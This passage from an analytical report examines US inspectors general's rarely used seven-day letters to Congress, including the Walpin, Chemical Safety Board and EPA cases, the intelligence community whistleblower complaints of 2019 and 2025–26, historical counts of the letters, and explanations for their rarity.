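The law lets an employee go to the intelligence committees directly if the IG does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately, but not if the IG does both and the agency head refuses to forward it. Even an employee who qualifies must first notify the agency head, through the IG, and then get and follow the agency head's directions on how to contact the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for giving those directions, and it bars courts from reviewing what the IG and the agency head do.

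PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy of the rules for IGs at other agencies, includes a procedure for some conflicts of interest. If an agency head decides that a complaint would create a conflict, the agency head returns it to the IG, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence instead. But the agency head judges whether a conflict exists, and the separate rules for the Director's own IG contain no similar procedure for a complaint about the Director.

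### The 2019 complaint about the President

On 25 July 2019 President Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An intelligence employee complained to Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's IG, that the President was using his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election. Atkinson found the complaint appeared credible and judged it an urgent concern. He sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, which gave Maguire until 2 September to forward it to Congress.

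Maguire did not forward the complaint. The Director's office had consulted the Justice Department, whose legal opinion is dated 3 September, one day after the seven days ran out. *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, because the President's alleged conduct on a call with a foreign leader did not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the Director's authority. Under that reading, the Director had no duty to send the complaint to the committees.

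This was a serious legal argument, since the definition did have limits and a president's diplomacy is not obviously an intelligence activity. But the opinion found only that the law did not require Maguire to forward the complaint, not that it barred him from doing so. The arrangement was also hard to defend, because the complaint was about the President and Maguire followed the legal view of a department under the President's control. Atkinson, whose job was to assess such complaints, had reached the opposite view.

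Congress learned of the complaint from Atkinson, who wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee on 9 September that he had received an urgent complaint and that Maguire had not passed it on. He did not disclose its contents. The committee issued a subpoena, newspapers reported what the complaint was about, and the administration gave the complaint to the intelligence committees on 25 September, 30 days after Maguire received it. The public could read a redacted version the next day.

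The IG's direct contact with Congress achieved what the pass-through rule was supposed to achieve. This depended on an IG willing to report a disagreement with his own Director and a committee that wanted to know more. Atkinson also had an advantage that most IGs lack, because the law required him to report unresolved differences to the committees.

The Director's office later reopened the argument about the complaint's merits, criticizing Atkinson in a press release for relying on second-hand information and on witnesses it called biased (ODNI, 2026). The criticism concerns how he judged credibility, and the legal test was only whether the complaint "appears credible". It does little to justify the delay, because the opinion that released Maguire from his duty was based on the complaint's subject, not its credibility.

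Congress changed the law in response to this kind of dispute. In March 2022 it gave the IG "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. That December it widened the definition to cover intelligence activities "of the Federal Government", whether or not they are under the Director's authority. An official who repeated the 2019 argument would now contradict the statute, but still wouldn't have to answer to a court.

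Congress made no matching change to the seven-day letter. An agency head could still claim that an IG's report was not about "the administration of programs and operations", and so section 405(e) did not require anyone to forward it. That claim would be weaker than the one in 2019, because the IG's own awareness of a problem triggers the duty. But the IG Act does not give the IG final authority to decide whether a report falls under the section.

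### The 2025–26 complaint about the Director

The next major dispute concerned a complaint that an employee filed in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It reached the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the intelligence committees, on 2 February 2026. That date comes from a letter to Gabbard from Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees (Senator Warner's office, 2026). The complaint took between 247 and 277 days to reach the group, depending on which day in May it was filed.

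Much about the complaint remains secret. One allegation concerned Gabbard's handling of classified information. Another was that her general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, according to *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 590 The Answer. Gabbard's office called the allegations baseless and politically motivated.

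The facts favoured the complainant less than in 2019. The acting IG, Tamara Johnson, decided in June 2025 that the matter would be an urgent concern if true, according to the broadcaster KION. But Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe* reports that she found the claims against Gabbard not credible and could not reach a conclusion about allegations concerning another agency. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, denied that anyone had told him of such findings.

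Johnson's finding makes the seven-day deadline harder to apply. The law requires the IG to decide whether a complaint appears credible and, "upon making such a determination", to send it to the Director. That wording could include a decision that the complaint is not credible. But the law also gives employees a separate way to reach the committees if the IG does not find their complaint credible, and they would have little need for it if every complaint went to Congress anyway. Warner and Himes relied on a clearer duty, writing that the Director must tell the complainant how to approach the committees securely even if the IG rejects the complaint.

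The complainant had not received those directions. Bakaj said that Gabbard had held the complaint back for eight months on the grounds that it needed legal review, as Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. He threatened to go to the committees without directions if none came by a deadline. Gabbard's office warned that his team could be prosecuted if it disclosed classified information, according to The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard whistleblower hits her with ultimatum over secret complaint*. The complainant therefore needed directions from the subject of the complaint to reach the committees lawfully, and risked a criminal case by going without them.

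KRDO reported that Christopher Fox, who succeeded Johnson as IG, described the underlying intelligence as the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent-concern complaint to his office. Fox wrote that officials would ordinarily brief the Gang of Eight on such material only orally. This sensitivity may explain why the IG kept the complaint in a safe and why the lawmakers saw a heavily redacted copy, but it does not easily explain why the complainant went eight months without directions.

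Gabbard's explanation, according to Fox's letter to Congress, was that her acting general counsel had never told her she still had to provide security guidance. If that is right, the complaint could have been held up without anyone deciding to bury it, because a step with no deadline fell to an official who did not know about it. Her aides maintained that the office had given the guidance needed to send the complaint to Congress, but Warner and Himes understood on 24 February that the complainant still had none.

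The persistence of members of Congress seems to have mattered more than the procedure. Warner said the Gang of Eight had negotiated with Gabbard for six months to obtain the complaint. The law allows complainants to tell the intelligence committees that they have submitted something to the IG, and when, so members at least have something to ask about. The *Wall Street Journal* also revealed the complaint's existence around the time the lawmakers gained access to it.

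After the complaint arrived, members of the Gang of Eight asked for the intelligence report behind it. The Director's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. Warner and Himes called the claim unprecedented for a report of this kind and asked who had made it, when and on what basis. A committee that receives a seven-day letter on time could face the same obstacle, because section 405(e) requires the agency head to forward the IG's report but not the evidence behind it.

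## How often seven-day letters have been sent and what followed

Inspectors general almost never send seven-day letters. In the most recent official count, which covers fiscal years 2008 to 2010, only one letter was sent among 62 IGs, whose offices would have written about 372 semiannual reports in the same period. But official counts cover less than half of the time since 1978, and only three letters can be traced in public records from the original problem to the outcome.

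### The official counts

The IGs' coordinating council ran the first survey of seven-day letters in June 1986. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, six IGs had sent eight letters by then. When the council updated its survey in 1989, the total was ten letters from seven IGs.

In its 1988 review, the committee urged IGs to make "a greater effort" to report serious problems in seven-day letters. It argued that a letter need not reflect badly on managers, because an IG could send one even if the agency had agreed to act, and could describe what the agency was doing. IGs do not seem to have taken the advice, since the count of letters for most of the next decade was zero.

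GAO sent questionnaires to 57 IGs in 1998, and all but the CIA's responded. None of the 56 reported using a seven-day letter between 1 January 1990 and 30 April 1998. The answers were anonymous, so GAO could not follow them up, and it did not verify them independently.

Many respondents had also arrived partway through the period. About two thirds of the presidentially appointed IGs in office in June 1998 had served only three to five years, and nine IG posts were vacant. An IG who took office in 1994 would have needed office files or a colleague's memory to know about a letter from 1991. Still, a letter this unusual is hard to forget, so the true figure is probably zero or very close to it.

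GAO asked IGs about seven-day letters again for a report it published in September 2011. One of the 62 IGs it surveyed had sent a letter in fiscal years 2008 through 2010. For comparison, in fiscal 2009 alone IGs reported about 6,100 indictments and $43.3 billion in potential savings.

Sixty-two IG offices sent one seven-day letter in three years, a rate of about one per 186 office-years (62 offices times three years). The true number of office-years is probably a little lower, because up to five of the offices were new, but it should not be below 171. The single letter is a bigger weakness, because one more would have doubled the rate.

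IGs sent seven-day letters much more often in the early years. The 1978 Act created 12 IG offices, and by 1988 Congress had authorized 21. Depending on when the later ones opened, the offices had operated for a combined 92 to 161 years by June 1986. IGs sent eight letters in that time, or one for every 12 to 20 office-years, which is roughly ten times the rate of 2008 to 2010.

| Period | Letters | Office-years | Rate |
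|---|---|---|---|
| October 1978 to June 1986 | 8 | About 92 to 161 | One in 12 to 20 |
| January 1990 to April 1998 | 0 | Up to 467 | None |
| October 2007 to September 2010 | 1 | About 171 to 186 | One in 171 to 186 |

*The Firing of the Inspector General* (2009), a report by the Republican staff of the Senate Finance Committee and the House Oversight Committee, gives a different figure of one letter a year. The staff took it from Kaiser and Duffy's 1998 review. The figure fits the first decade, when IGs sent ten letters in about eleven years, but it is wrong for the 1990s if GAO's count is right.

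### The 2012 inquiry

On 3 August 2012, Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to 73 IGs to get a newer count. A spending scandal at the General Services Administration, which Congress had learned about late, prompted his request. Federal News Network reported that he asked how many seven-day letters the IGs had sent since January 2009 and whether they had investigated serious wrongdoing without ever telling Congress.

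Calvin Scovel, the Department of Transportation's IG, replied three weeks later that his office had sent no seven-day letters since January 2009 and knew of no particularly serious or flagrant problem at the department that Congress had not heard about (DOT OIG 2012). He pointed to what the office had done instead, including providing testimony or written statements for 31 congressional hearings over the same period.

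One answer out of 73 is weak evidence about the rest. The committee does not appear to have published a tally, so the inquiry gives no usable total.

### What the counts miss

No official count appears to exist for any later period. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 guide to IGs explains the letter but does not say how often IGs have used it. Neither GAO survey covered May 1998 to September 2007. Altogether, the official counts omit about 26 of the 48 years since the IG Act became law.

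At one letter per 186 office-years, IGs would have sent about six letters under the seven-day duty since GAO's last count. This rough estimate assumes that the 68 IGs the duty now covers would have worked about 1,100 office-years between October 2010 and December 2026. Two letters from those years are well known. Any others could be classified or unpublished, but the rate is based on a single letter, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several in either direction.

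The Washington Times (2014) reported that Issa told a hearing in June 2014 that his committee had received only two seven-day letters in all his time on it. He may have meant the known letters of 2009 and 2013.

Classified letters are the most likely to be missing from GAO's surveys. The CIA's IG did not answer the first survey, and the second left out IGs who worked under separate laws, including the CIA's. The second did cover the National Security Agency and three other defence intelligence agencies, which narrows the gap.

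The counts also leave out letters that IGs threatened but never sent. One IG told GAO in 1998 that the agency had responded both times the IG threatened to send a letter.

### The 2009 letter about a grant settlement

GAO did not name the IG behind the one seven-day letter in its 2011 survey. It said that a presidentially appointed IG who objected to a settlement with a grantee delivered the letter to an acting agency head on 6 May 2009, and that the agency head sent it to Congress on 12 May. These details identify Gerald Walpin, the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, which funds the AmeriCorps volunteer programme. The Republican staff report gives the same delivery date for his letter, and the agency's correspondence confirms the date it went to Congress.

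The grantee was St. HOPE Academy, a charter school organization in Sacramento that had received $847,673 in AmeriCorps money. Its founder was Kevin Johnson, a former professional basketball player and an acquaintance of President Obama. Walpin's office investigated allegations that Johnson had AmeriCorps members wash his car, run his errands and do political work. On 24 September 2008 the agency suspended Johnson, St. HOPE and a colleague, Dana Gonzalez, from receiving federal grants.

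Sacramento elected Johnson mayor that November. Three months later Congress passed a large economic stimulus, and people in the city began to worry that Sacramento could lose its share because its mayor was suspended. Federal prosecutors and the agency then negotiated a settlement. They asked Walpin's office for its view on 1 April 2009, received it the next day, and finished negotiating without him.

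| Term | What Walpin's office recommended, 2 April | What the parties agreed, 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | $100,000 to $170,000 | $73,836.50 |
| Paid later | $370,000 to $400,000 over five years | $350,000 over ten years, plus interest |
| Total before interest | $470,000 to $570,000 | $423,836.50 |
| Suspension | Decide it separately | Lift it |

The totals are fairly close. Walpin cared more about the suspension and whether the government would ever collect the $350,000. He thought the suspension should depend on whether Johnson could be trusted with future grants. St. HOPE, not Johnson, owed the money, and Johnson's lawyer had told prosecutors in March that St. HOPE's finances looked "grim indeed".

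Walpin sent his letter 27 days after the parties signed the settlement, too late to stop it. According to Youth Today's *National Service Agency Firing Draws Heat* (2009), he wrote that the settlement left the impression that relief from a suspension "can be bought", and he added that media pressure and politics seemed to have affected the agency's decisions.

The acting chief executive, Nicola Goren, forwarded the letter on the sixth day. She enclosed the prosecutors' announcement of the settlement but declined to comment on the letter's substance because Lawrence Brown, the acting US attorney in the case, had complained about Walpin's conduct to the IGs' Integrity Committee. Youth Today reported that the Congressional Research Service later called that complaint irrelevant to the requirement for comments. But the law lets the agency head decide what the comments contain, so a nearly empty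 response may have been lawful, though unhelpful.

Goren's full reply came on 18 June, 43 days after the letter and a week after the White House told Congress it was removing Walpin. The Corporation for National and Community Service (2009) argued in the reply that it had kept Walpin out of the final talks because of his own behaviour. He had published an opinion article about the case in the *Sacramento Bee* during the negotiations, and his office's home page had carried a flashing announcement of the suspension for months. The agency's general counsel, Frank Trinity, also complained that Walpin's staff had given managers documents saying that St. HOPE's volunteers did no tutoring, but had not given them a letter from St. HOPE's lawyer saying that the volunteers did a good deal of it. Walpin answered that managers "had only to ask" for the letter.

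That was a fair complaint, because whether the tutoring took place affected how much money St. HOPE should repay. The agency was less convincing about the $350,000. It stressed that the settlement gave the government an enforceable judgment for the full amount, but the government could collect only what the debtor could pay. Trinity also acknowledged to congressional staff that any government claim on St. HOPE's property would rank behind the main mortgage.

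### How Walpin lost his job

Before the letter went to Congress, Walpin told congressional staff that the agency's managers might retaliate against him for sending it.

On 20 May Walpin criticized the settlement and the agency's leaders at a meeting of its board. Some board members thought he became confused and disoriented when they questioned him, while his deputy thought he had merely lost his place in his notes. The chairman, Alan Solomont, went to the White House that day to complain about him. The next day Trinity (2009) listed the agency's grievances in *Gerald Walpin's Performance and Conduct as Inspector General*. One was the seven-day letter itself, which Trinity called "contrary to the applicable provisions" of the law.

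On 10 June, 35 days after the letter, Norman Eisen, the President's special counsel for ethics, called Walpin and told him to resign or be fired. Walpin refused, and the White House removed him within 45 minutes. It notified Congress the next day.

In his notice, President Obama said only that he had lost confidence in Walpin. Members of both parties asked for a fuller explanation, and the White House gave several reasons. It first cited Brown's complaint, then the board meeting. Eisen wrote to senators that Walpin had seemed "confused, disoriented" there, Courthouse News reported. White House briefing notes in a file from the House Oversight Committee (2012) record earlier complaints that Goren and her staff made about Walpin during the presidential transition, months before the letter.

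Congress paid more attention to the firing than to the settlement. The Republican staff of the two committees interviewed witnesses and read more than 4,300 pages of documents. They concluded that Eisen had relied on Solomont, Goren and Trinity, two of whom Walpin had just criticized, and that he had not asked Walpin's office for its account. They also found that the evidence did not support Brown's complaint. The staff were the President's political opponents, and they admitted that their review was incomplete because the White House had withheld key documents. Only the Democratic majority could have compelled the White House to produce them, and no committee did.

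Walpin sued to get his job back, arguing that the President had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal district court dismissed the case on 17 June 2010, in an opinion by Judge Roberts (2010), *Walpin v. Corporation for National and Community Service*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2011, in an opinion by Judge Henderson (2011), *Walpin v. Corporation for National & Community Services*, because Walpin had not shown the clear right to relief needed for an order compelling officials to reinstate him. Both courts ruled on the procedure for removing him and did not decide whether he deserved to lose his job.

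The letter probably contributed to his removal, but the public record is not enough to separate its effect from that of the rest of the quarrel. Trinity's memo shows that the agency held the letter against him, and the timing suggests a connection. But relations had been bad since the transition, and Solomont went to the White House because of the board meeting.

In 2011, GAO ended its account of the case by saying that the issues "were resolved by the President", without mentioning that the President had removed the IG.

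### The 2013 letter about the Chemical Safety Board

The EPA's IG also serves as IG for the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a small agency that investigates industrial accidents. In February 2013 the IG's office received a complaint that the board's leaders were using private email accounts for official business. The office asked for the emails three times in May. A private lawyer working for the board handed over some records, many of them heavily redacted, and withheld others, citing attorney-client privilege. The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, did not hand over any records.

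Inspector General Arthur Elkins warned the U.S. Chemical Safety Board four weeks before he sent a seven-day letter. In *Lack of cooperation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Elkins (2014) told Congress that Moure-Eraso formally refused on 7 August to hand over records. The next day, Elkins threatened to send the letter unless the records arrived by 23 August. The board asked for more time, and he extended the deadline to 29 August. On 27 August, the board's special counsel acknowledged that the board had the documents. Moure-Eraso refused again on 29 August, and Elkins sent the letter on 5 September.

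Elkins sent the letter almost seven months after the original complaint, but it was about the refusal, and the final refusal had come a week earlier. The threat of a letter also did not work in this case.

The board forwarded the letter to Congress with its response, as the law required. Moure-Eraso argued that giving the emails to the IG would forfeit their confidentiality, and he attached an opinion from a law professor the board had paid. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, explained that the board feared its opponents in litigation over personnel matters might be able to obtain its legal strategy.

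The board's worry was understandable but a poor reason to refuse, because the IG Act gave Elkins access to all of the agency's records and made no exception for legal advice. Accepting the board's argument would also let an agency withhold documents from its IG by copying a lawyer on them.

The letter changed nothing at first. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on 19 June 2014, 287 days after Elkins sent the letter, and he testified that he was "still in the same position". He told the members that without follow-up from Congress, "the letter is without teeth". Issa, who chaired the hearing, called seven-day letters "a 911 call to this committee" and said the committee took them very seriously. The hearing was slow to come, but the committee's staff had been investigating before then and published a report on the board that day.

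After the hearing, the committee told the board to hand over the emails. The board sent a batch a week later, but it included none of the emails Elkins wanted from the chairman's private account, according to The Hill's *Chemical board still not cooperating, investigator says* (2014). The board later sent more emails, this time without redactions, and the IG's office was able to finish its investigation.

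Investigators found that Moure-Eraso, general counsel Richard Loeb and managing director Daniel Horowitz had used private email for board business and had not kept the messages as official records. Moure-Eraso and Loeb did so deliberately, to keep some matters off the board's systems. Loeb said the practice stopped after interviews in March 2013, but investigators found a private email among the three men dated 21 August, when the board was refusing to hand over its records.

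The IG's office sent these findings to President Obama on 22 January 2015, 504 days after the seven-day letter. Patrick Sullivan, who ran the office's investigations, explained this unusual step in his testimony that March, *The EPA OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation* (Sullivan, 2015). He said the President was the "only option" because the chairman effectively reported to nobody else. Sullivan still could not say with confidence that the board had produced everything in the original request. Moure-Eraso resigned later that month.

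This letter eventually worked, and the IG got most of the evidence and completed the case. The IG got the documents because a committee held a hearing and then ordered their release. The board met the seven-day deadline, but that had little to do with the outcome.

### The 2019 letter about the EPA's chief of staff

The same IG's office sent another seven-day letter on 29 October 2019, this time about the EPA itself. Charles Sheehan, the acting IG, told the administrator, Andrew Wheeler, that Wheeler's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, was refusing to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. Among other things, the office wanted to know how Jackson had obtained a scientist's testimony to Congress before she gave it.

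Wheeler sent the letter to Congress in early November with a rebuttal from the agency's lawyers, who defended Jackson's conduct. Members of Congress criticized Jackson, but he kept his post until early 2020, when he left to work for the mining industry's trade association.

Sending the report to the agency head first made more sense for this letter than for the other two. Walpin was complaining to Goren about a settlement she supported, and Elkins was complaining to Moure-Eraso about Moure-Eraso's own conduct. Wheeler could have ordered his chief of staff, who was refusing to answer questions, to answer them. Instead, he sent Congress a defence.

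### Similar letters in 2025 and 2026

No confirmed seven-day letter from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, but at least two IGs wrote letters in those years about the kind of obstruction that Elkins and Sheehan had reported.

One was René Rocque, the acting IG at the Department of Education. In the spring of 2025 she wrote that the department was interfering with her office's ability to carry out an independent and timely review. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, President Trump removed her as acting IG on 4 June, less than two weeks later. The interval was shorter than Walpin's 35 days, but Trump had already dismissed many IGs that year, so the timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it would otherwise be.

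The other was Joseph Cuffari's letter of 2 March 2026 about the Department of Homeland Security. He accused its leaders of "systematically obstructing" his office and listed 11 instances in which the department had blocked access to records and databases. He called one refusal, which affected a criminal investigation with national security implications, "particularly egregious", according to Raw Story's *Noem accused in scathing letter of 'systematic obstruction'* (2026), which relayed reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico*.

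Cuffari's complaint would easily have met the standard Elkins applied in 2013, when Elkins treated the refusal of one set of emails as a serious and flagrant problem. But Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* notes that Cuffari addressed his complaint to the committees, so counting it as a seven-day letter would confuse two routes to Congress. The same applies to Rocque's complaint, unless evidence emerges that she invoked the seven-day rule.

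### Obstruction or failing programmes

Inspectors general have sent at least 13 seven-day letters since 1978, based on the surveys and the known cases. They sent ten by 1989 and one each in 2009, 2013 and 2019. The subjects of 11 are known, including the first eight, which the House committee's 1988 review sorted by topic, and the three sent since 2009.

| Subject | 1978 to 1986 | 2009 to 2019 | Total |
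|---|---|---|---|
| A serious problem in an agency's programmes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Obstruction of the IG | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Too little money for the IG's office | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Opposition to a bill in Congress | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Only four of the 11 letters reported a serious failure in the agency's own work, the kind of problem the law most obviously covers. Two concerned obstruction of the IG, or four if inadequate funding counts as obstruction. The three letters opposing legislation are the oddest, since a pending bill is hardly a flagrant abuse inside an agency. Walpin's letter belongs under programmes because it was mainly about the handling of a grant, though he also objected to being excluded from the talks.

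With so few letters, the apparent shift in subject from programmes to obstruction could be chance. The two obstruction letters both came from the EPA's IGs, so they may reflect that office's habits more than a general trend.

The Chemical Safety Board case shows how an IG may use a seven-day letter for one problem and ordinary reporting for another. In September 2013, the month of the seven-day letter about emails, Elkins's office used its ordinary letter on the board's management challenges to report that the board was not investigating all the accidents the law required it to. The board had opened an investigation into one of the 65 such accidents in 2012.

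## Why inspectors general so rarely send the letter

Inspectors general usually say they send so few seven-day letters because agencies fix serious problems before a letter becomes necessary. That may well be true, but they would also send few letters if they had easier ways to reach Congress, if hardly any problems seemed serious enough, or if they feared the consequences for themselves.

### The threat may be enough

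IGs told the House Committee on Government Operations for its 1988 review that they found the seven-day requirement very useful, although by 1986 only six of them had ever used it. The letter may be useful even when it isn't sent, because an agency head who knows that the IG could report a scandal to Congress within a week has a good reason to deal with it first. In 2011, GAO similarly attributed the near-absence of letters to agencies generally resolving issues before an IG needed to write.

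The evidence for this is weak. GAO gave no examples of problems that agencies resolved in this way, and an IG who had kept quiet about an embarrassing problem would have reason to give the same answer. Only three threats have known outcomes. One IG told GAO in 1998 that two had worked, and the Chemical Safety Board defied the third.

### Easier ways to reach Congress

A phone call to a committee takes minutes and doesn't go through the agency head. IGs also testify, brief staff and write ordinary letters, and since 2016 they have had to post their recommendations online within three days of giving the agency a final report. An IG with these options may see little point in a seven-day letter, which gives the agency a week to prepare its defence.

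The Department of Education OIG (2025) chose an ordinary letter in a case that could easily have justified a seven-day one. René Rocque, then the acting IG, had spent six weeks trying to get documents and interviews for a review of the department's staff cuts. Her office met senior officials on 22 May 2025 without success. The next day a department lawyer told the office that the department had cancelled the interviews and would insist on having its own lawyer at any new ones. Rocque wrote to three House panels that day, citing her "dual reporting requirement", and sent the secretary a copy. If she had sent a seven-day letter instead, the secretary could have waited until 30 May to pass it to Congress.

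But easier ways to inform Congress explain the low number of letters better than they explain the decline. The three-day rule came too late to explain why IGs reported no letters in the 1990s. IGs in the early 1980s also had telephones and hearings, yet they sent letters roughly ten times as often as IGs did from 2008 to 2010.

### A bar that inspectors general raised themselves

By 1986 IGs had reportedly decided to keep the letter for situations "so egregious as to require congressional oversight to produce a satisfactory resolution". Under the IG Act, the only test is how serious the problem is. The IGs added a second condition, that the agency would not fix the problem without help from Congress. Under their test, they would not send a letter about even a disastrous problem if the agency head promptly agreed to fix it. The House committee disagreed and told IGs they could send one even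 when the agency was cooperating.

The law's vague wording probably makes this caution easier, but it can't fully explain it. The words "particularly serious or flagrant" have been there since 1978, and three of the first eight letters merely opposed bills in Congress, so at least some early IGs must not have thought the bar was very high. The custom may also reinforce itself, though nobody seems to have tested this. An IG who learns that nobody has sent a letter for years may conclude that only a catastrophe would justify one.

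### What a letter costs the sender

IGs need the agency head's cooperation for records, budgets and much else, and they have to keep working with that person after Congress has read the letter. The House committee's review describes what can happen when an IG is too anxious to please. The Interior Department's IG investigated whether someone had leaked sensitive data before a 1982 sale of coal leases. The day before Congress held a hearing on the sale, he gave the secretary a report that found no evidence of a leak. GAO later found evidence of a leak and strong signs that he had stopped before following up all the significant leads. The secretary, who had left office by then, acknowledged that he had probably pressed the IG to finish, but the IG said he couldn't recall.

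An IG who goes to Congress can also lose the job. Gerald Walpin lost his job 35 days after his 2009 letter. Michael Atkinson told Congress in 2019 that the acting Director of National Intelligence was withholding a complaint about the President, and he lost his job in April 2020. Public Citizen counts Atkinson's removal among those that resulted from an IG passing a whistleblower's disclosure to Congress.

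GAO's 2011 survey offers some indirect evidence that IGs worry about this. Congress had just required a two-thirds vote before a board or commission could remove its IG, and GAO asked the 26 IGs affected what difference the rule made. Twenty said it enhanced their independence and five said it had no effect. The answers suggest that most had felt vulnerable to removal, but they don't prove that these IGs had been holding back, since almost anyone would welcome more job security.

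Only some of the few known letters fit this explanation. Arthur Elkins sent his 2013 letter to the chairman of a board that could not remove him, a situation in which a cautious IG would feel safest. But Charles Sheehan was only an acting IG in 2019 when he accused the chief of staff of his own agency.

### Why a low count cannot settle the question

Suppose that a letter to Congress about an unfixed problem would cause the agency head 100 units of trouble, counting everything from bad publicity to a hostile hearing, and that fixing the problem would cause F units. If the agency head thinks the IG will send a letter with probability p, then doing nothing causes an expected 100p units of trouble. The agency head fixes the problem when F is less than 100p.

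Suppose also that F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and that the agency head judges p correctly. Out of 100 serious problems, the agency head then fixes 100p. The IG sends a letter for a fraction p of the rest, or 100 × p × (1 − p) letters.

| Chance that the IG would send a letter | Problems the agency fixes first | Letters to Congress | Problems neither fixed nor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
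| 1% | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0 |

Congress gets about one letter whether agency heads are almost certain that the IG would write or almost certain that the IG wouldn't. In the first case agencies have fixed 99 of the 100 problems, while in the second 98 problems are still there and Congress doesn't know about them.

By these numbers, if agency heads go from fully believing the threat to only half believing it, the number of letters rises from 1 to 25, because they start taking chances and IGs still sometimes write. A sudden run of letters could therefore be a sign that IGs are losing influence over agencies.

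The model leaves out a good deal, including phone calls, which would reduce the number of letters at every level of p. It also assumes that an agency head would always rather fix a problem than have the IG send a letter. If that were false for one problem in ten, Congress would get ten letters per hundred problems even when the IG was certain to write. This counts slightly against the idea that threats alone explain the 1990s. If everyone believed the threat and 56 IGs still reported no letters in more than eight years, there must have been very few stubborn agency heads or very few serious problems, and nobody knows how many serious problems there were.

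### What would tell the explanations apart

Other observations would be more informative than another count of letters.

| Observation | If the threat works | If other channels do the job | If IGs don't dare to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private threats of a letter | Fairly common, and agencies then act | Rare | Rare |
| A scandal the IG knew about reaches the newspapers | The agency has already dealt with it | The committee already knew | The problem is unfixed and the committee is surprised |
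| IGs gain more job security | Little change | Little change | More threats and more letters |

Records of private threats to send the letter would be the most useful evidence, but almost none are public apart from the two threats that one IG described to GAO. Congress introduced the two-thirds rule for some IGs and not others in 2010, which should make the effect of job security easier to study, but GAO's count of letters stopped in September of that year. The remaining evidence comes from scandals, one of which is fairly well documented.

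### The Las Vegas conference

The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, held a regional training conference in Las Vegas in October 2010. It cost about $800,000, according to Federal News Network. The agency's IG, Brian Miller, investigated the spending for nearly a year before the story became public in April 2012. Representative Darrell Issa complained that the agency's leaders and the IG had known about the inquiry all along while "Congress remained in the dark", according to Government Executive's *Lawmaker seeks more frequent alerts from inspectors general* (2012).

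If Issa's account is right, Miller didn't use easier channels to inform Congress either, so their availability doesn't explain why he sent no seven-day letter. At least one semiannual report to Congress was due during his investigation.

The threat of a letter doesn't explain much either. The agency had already spent the money, so its leaders could not avoid the scandal by fixing the problem. They could still discipline people and tighten the rules, and Miller may have pressed them to, but there is no public sign that he threatened to send a letter if they didn't.

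Miller pursued an inquiry that embarrassed his own agency, so fear probably doesn't explain why he sent no letter. The high bar for sending one is a better explanation, since an $800,000 conference is a small item for an agency of that kind. Miller was also still gathering facts, and many investigators would want to finish before telling any outsider. IGs don't have to disclose confidential details of open criminal investigations, but secrecy is a weaker excuse than usual here because the agency's leaders already knew.

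The inspector general was probably wary of reporting unfinished work, and a wasteful conference didn't meet the test for a seven-day letter. Congress took a very different view of how serious the waste was once newspapers reported it.

### The 2012 dispute over what Congress should hear

Issa generalized from the case in his letter to 73 IGs that August. He objected to their practice of holding back the seven-day letter as a threat to pressure agency leaders. If the threat works, the agency fixes the problem and Congress never hears about it. He wanted IGs to stop using "the specter of communication with Congress for leverage" and to give information directly to members, committees and staff.

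The Act partly supports him. The duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" has no exception for problems an agency has agreed to fix. Congress might also want to know that an agency keeps having the same emergency, even if the agency deals with it each time.

Miller told Issa that he had got the message about coming to Congress "sooner, much sooner", according to Nextgov's *Issa demands IGs keep reform committee informed* (2012). The Department of Transportation's IG instead defended his approach, describing the seven-day letter as just one "specific mechanism" for keeping Congress informed, according to DOT OIG's *Letter to Chairman Issa Regarding Use of the Seven-Day Letter* (2012). This is a good answer if the office does tell Congress about everything serious, but an outsider can't easily check whether it does.

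A stronger reply to Issa is that IGs would lose their leverage, because an agency head could no longer escape a letter to Congress by fixing the problem. But the agency head could still hope for gentler treatment by fixing it. Suppose that a letter about an unfixed problem does the agency head 100 units of harm, as before, and a letter about a fixed one does only 30. Fixing the problem then spares the agency head 70 units, so the agency fixes about 70 problems in every 100, and Congress hears about all 100.

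Whether that is an improvement depends on how often agency heads believe the IG's threats. If they almost always do, the IG gets 99 of 100 problems fixed and tells Congress about one, while reporting everything would leave 30 unfixed. An IG whom they believe only 10% of the time gets ten problems fixed, and would get 70 fixed by reporting everything. The figure of 30 is invented, and a committee that treated fixed and unfixed problems alike would remove the incentive to fix them. Issa's proposal therefore relies on members of Congress being lenient with agencies that own up, and they are not known for such leniency.

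### The removals since January 2025

President Trump fired 17 IGs on 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, and at least four more by March 2026. Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one. The emails firing the first 17 were identical apart from the name of the agency, and gave "changing priorities" as the only reason. The IG of the US Agency for International Development, Paul Martin, lost his job on 11 February 2025, one day after his office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened the agency's oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid.

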